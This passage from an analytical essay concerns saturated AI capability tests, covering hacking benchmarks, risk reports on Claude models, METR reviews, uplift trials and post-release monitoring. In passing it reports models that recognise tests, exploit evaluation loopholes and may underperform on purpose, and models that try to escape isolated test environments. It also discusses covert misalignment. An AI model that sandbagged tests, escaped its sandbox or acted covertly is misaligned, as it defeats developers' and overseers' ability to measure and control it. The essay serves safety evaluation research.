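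A low score rules out an ability only if the evaluator made a serious effort to get the best out of the model. One model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. A developer testing the same models without that work could have reported reassuring scores that were out of date a month later.

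A model might also score low on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Their main example is tests that overstate models' usefulness because real tasks are more complicated than benchmark items. If tests overstated dangerous abilities in the same way, developers would be too cautious, which is the safer mistake. But if a model recognized a test and held back, the test would understate its dangerous abilities, and developers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

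Saturation makes it harder to correct for the gap between test scores and performance in practice. If models usually did half as well in practice as on a certain test, an evaluator could expect about 20% from a model that scored 40%. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on the model's ability, so the evaluator has no estimate to halve.

### Hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. One of the hacking tests was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and the model solved every one on every attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and weaker model, had also scored 100%. Anthropic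 concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

CyberGym, a larger test with 1,507 tasks, was not yet saturated, and it separated two models that an evaluator would have judged equal from Cybench alone. Agents must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The difference is more than ten standard errors and means Mythos Preview had about 2.5 times the odds of completing a task.

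Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. According to *Section 1*, from the same set of summaries, the company instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work through a program called Project Glasswing. It could make this decision without knowing exactly how capable the model was, because the available evidence already justified caution.

The saturated tests also confused the public debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But equal scores near a test's maximum are weak evidence of equal ability, as the Cybench results show.

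Government tests had the same limitation. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated the test suite of the UK's AI Security Institute. Their estimated time horizons were well above the institute's earlier trends, but the estimates were very uncertain, so the institute could tell that progress had been faster than it expected, but not by how much.

### Harder hacking tests

Several groups are building replacement tests. Axios reports that Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark in late June 2026 that measures whether models can carry out the main steps of an attack. US federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Secrecy may protect such tests from contamination, but it prevents outsiders from checking them.

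Slater, whose company sells continuous AI-driven attack testing, considered public cyber benchmarks "useless" by the end of 2025. He wants tests of longer attacks in realistic environments that also record how much effort or money each attack takes. Recording this is sensible because attacks can keep getting easier or cheaper after the success rate reaches 100%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, since its results suggest that standard hacking challenges may be close to saturation. Those defenders could also improve along with the attackers.

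Realistic tests are also risky. Slater told Axios that models are getting better at trying to escape the isolated environments where evaluators run them. The more closely a test resembles a real network, the more an evaluator has to do to make sure the model can't reach one.

### From research tests to a staff survey

Developers' frameworks also cover models that could automate research and development, because this could make AI progress much faster and harder to control. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low catastrophic risk of this kind. By then, the models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support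 its conclusion.

Unlike a saturated test, a survey of employees who use a model every day can reveal failures at work that no benchmark covers. But 16 people are a small sample, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Because their experience is with current tools, they may also find it hard to judge what the model could do after several more months of work on the software around it.

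METR faced a similar problem in June, when it could not use its hardest tasks to set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model completed some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR therefore also used the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement is supported by the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task, such as which measures of success to focus on. But the trend is a weak basis for ruling out a capability, because it can't be used to predict the first model that breaks it.

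Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered February to July. According to a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

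METR wrote this review as part of its larger assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Measuring the pace of research avoids the ceiling of a task-based test, but an acceleration shows up in the data only after it has begun, and a warning that comes months late leaves less time to prepare.

### METR's October review

The August report also covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently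 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to do harm without being caught. It later claims that hidden misalignment is unlikely and that, if it exists, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For the worst kind, severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work. The first limitation it lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

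Estimates of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on whether a model is thought capable of causing a catastrophe covertly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has this ability, a 4% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 2%, or 20 times higher. A developer whose tests have saturated may not notice the change and would go on reporting 0.1%.

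Such an assurance also goes out of date quickly. METR's review appeared about three months after July 15. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons nearly doubled in that time. The August report focused on Mythos 5 and another model, so its reassurance about limited abilities applied partly to a model that METR could not bound with its own tasks.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version gave METR a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did.

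### Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold

A developer that can't rule out an ability can act as if the model has it. The first major cases were in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic took a similar approach with its Mythos 5 generation, releasing one model in two configurations because of its powerful capabilities. One of them, Claude Fable 5, has additional safeguards, including one that sends some requests about developing advanced AI to a less capable model.

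Assuming that a model has crossed a threshold is the most practical response to a saturated test, because the developer can act without measuring the ability exactly. But strict filters also block legitimate work, and a company that delays a model loses sales to competitors that don't. The approach also works only while the developer has stronger safeguards to adopt. Once a model has the strictest ones available, a developer that assumes it has crossed another threshold can do little except restrict access or stop.

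The safeguards also need testing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological content. The company's earlier risk assessment had relied on protection that was partly missing during that time, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

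### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare how well they do. These trials assess the risk more directly than a biology quiz, which a model can ace without being much use to a novice in a laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has very strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results" in such trials.

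Trials are slow and need many people. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time they have recruited 400 people and analyzed the results, the developer may have a better model.

The participants also can't build a real weapon, so researchers must use safer tasks and estimate what the results imply. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to assess how much material obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and ingredients, would hinder someone who had the knowledge. A trial that finds no benefit, like a low test score, may understate what the model can do, because more skilled or persistent users might have got more out of it. A trial is also saturated, as a test can be, if nearly everyone in the aided group succeeds.

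### Monitoring after release

Developers can also watch how people use a model and intervene when they find signs of danger. Amodei says in his statement that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Monitoring can reveal uses that no test designer thought of, but it can't establish that a model lacks an ability. For the most serious harms, missing even one case may be unacceptable.

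A monitoring record that shows no attempts at misuse can also be misleading. If monitoring catches 30% of serious attempts and three people try, there is a 34% chance that it catches none of them, leaving the developer with the same record as if nobody had tried. To interpret that record, the developer needs to know how often its monitoring misses an attempt, which requires another test with realistic attempts and known answers.

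Monitoring depends on the developer controlling access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights. If the model's tests were saturated when it was released, the developer can't correct the decision later.
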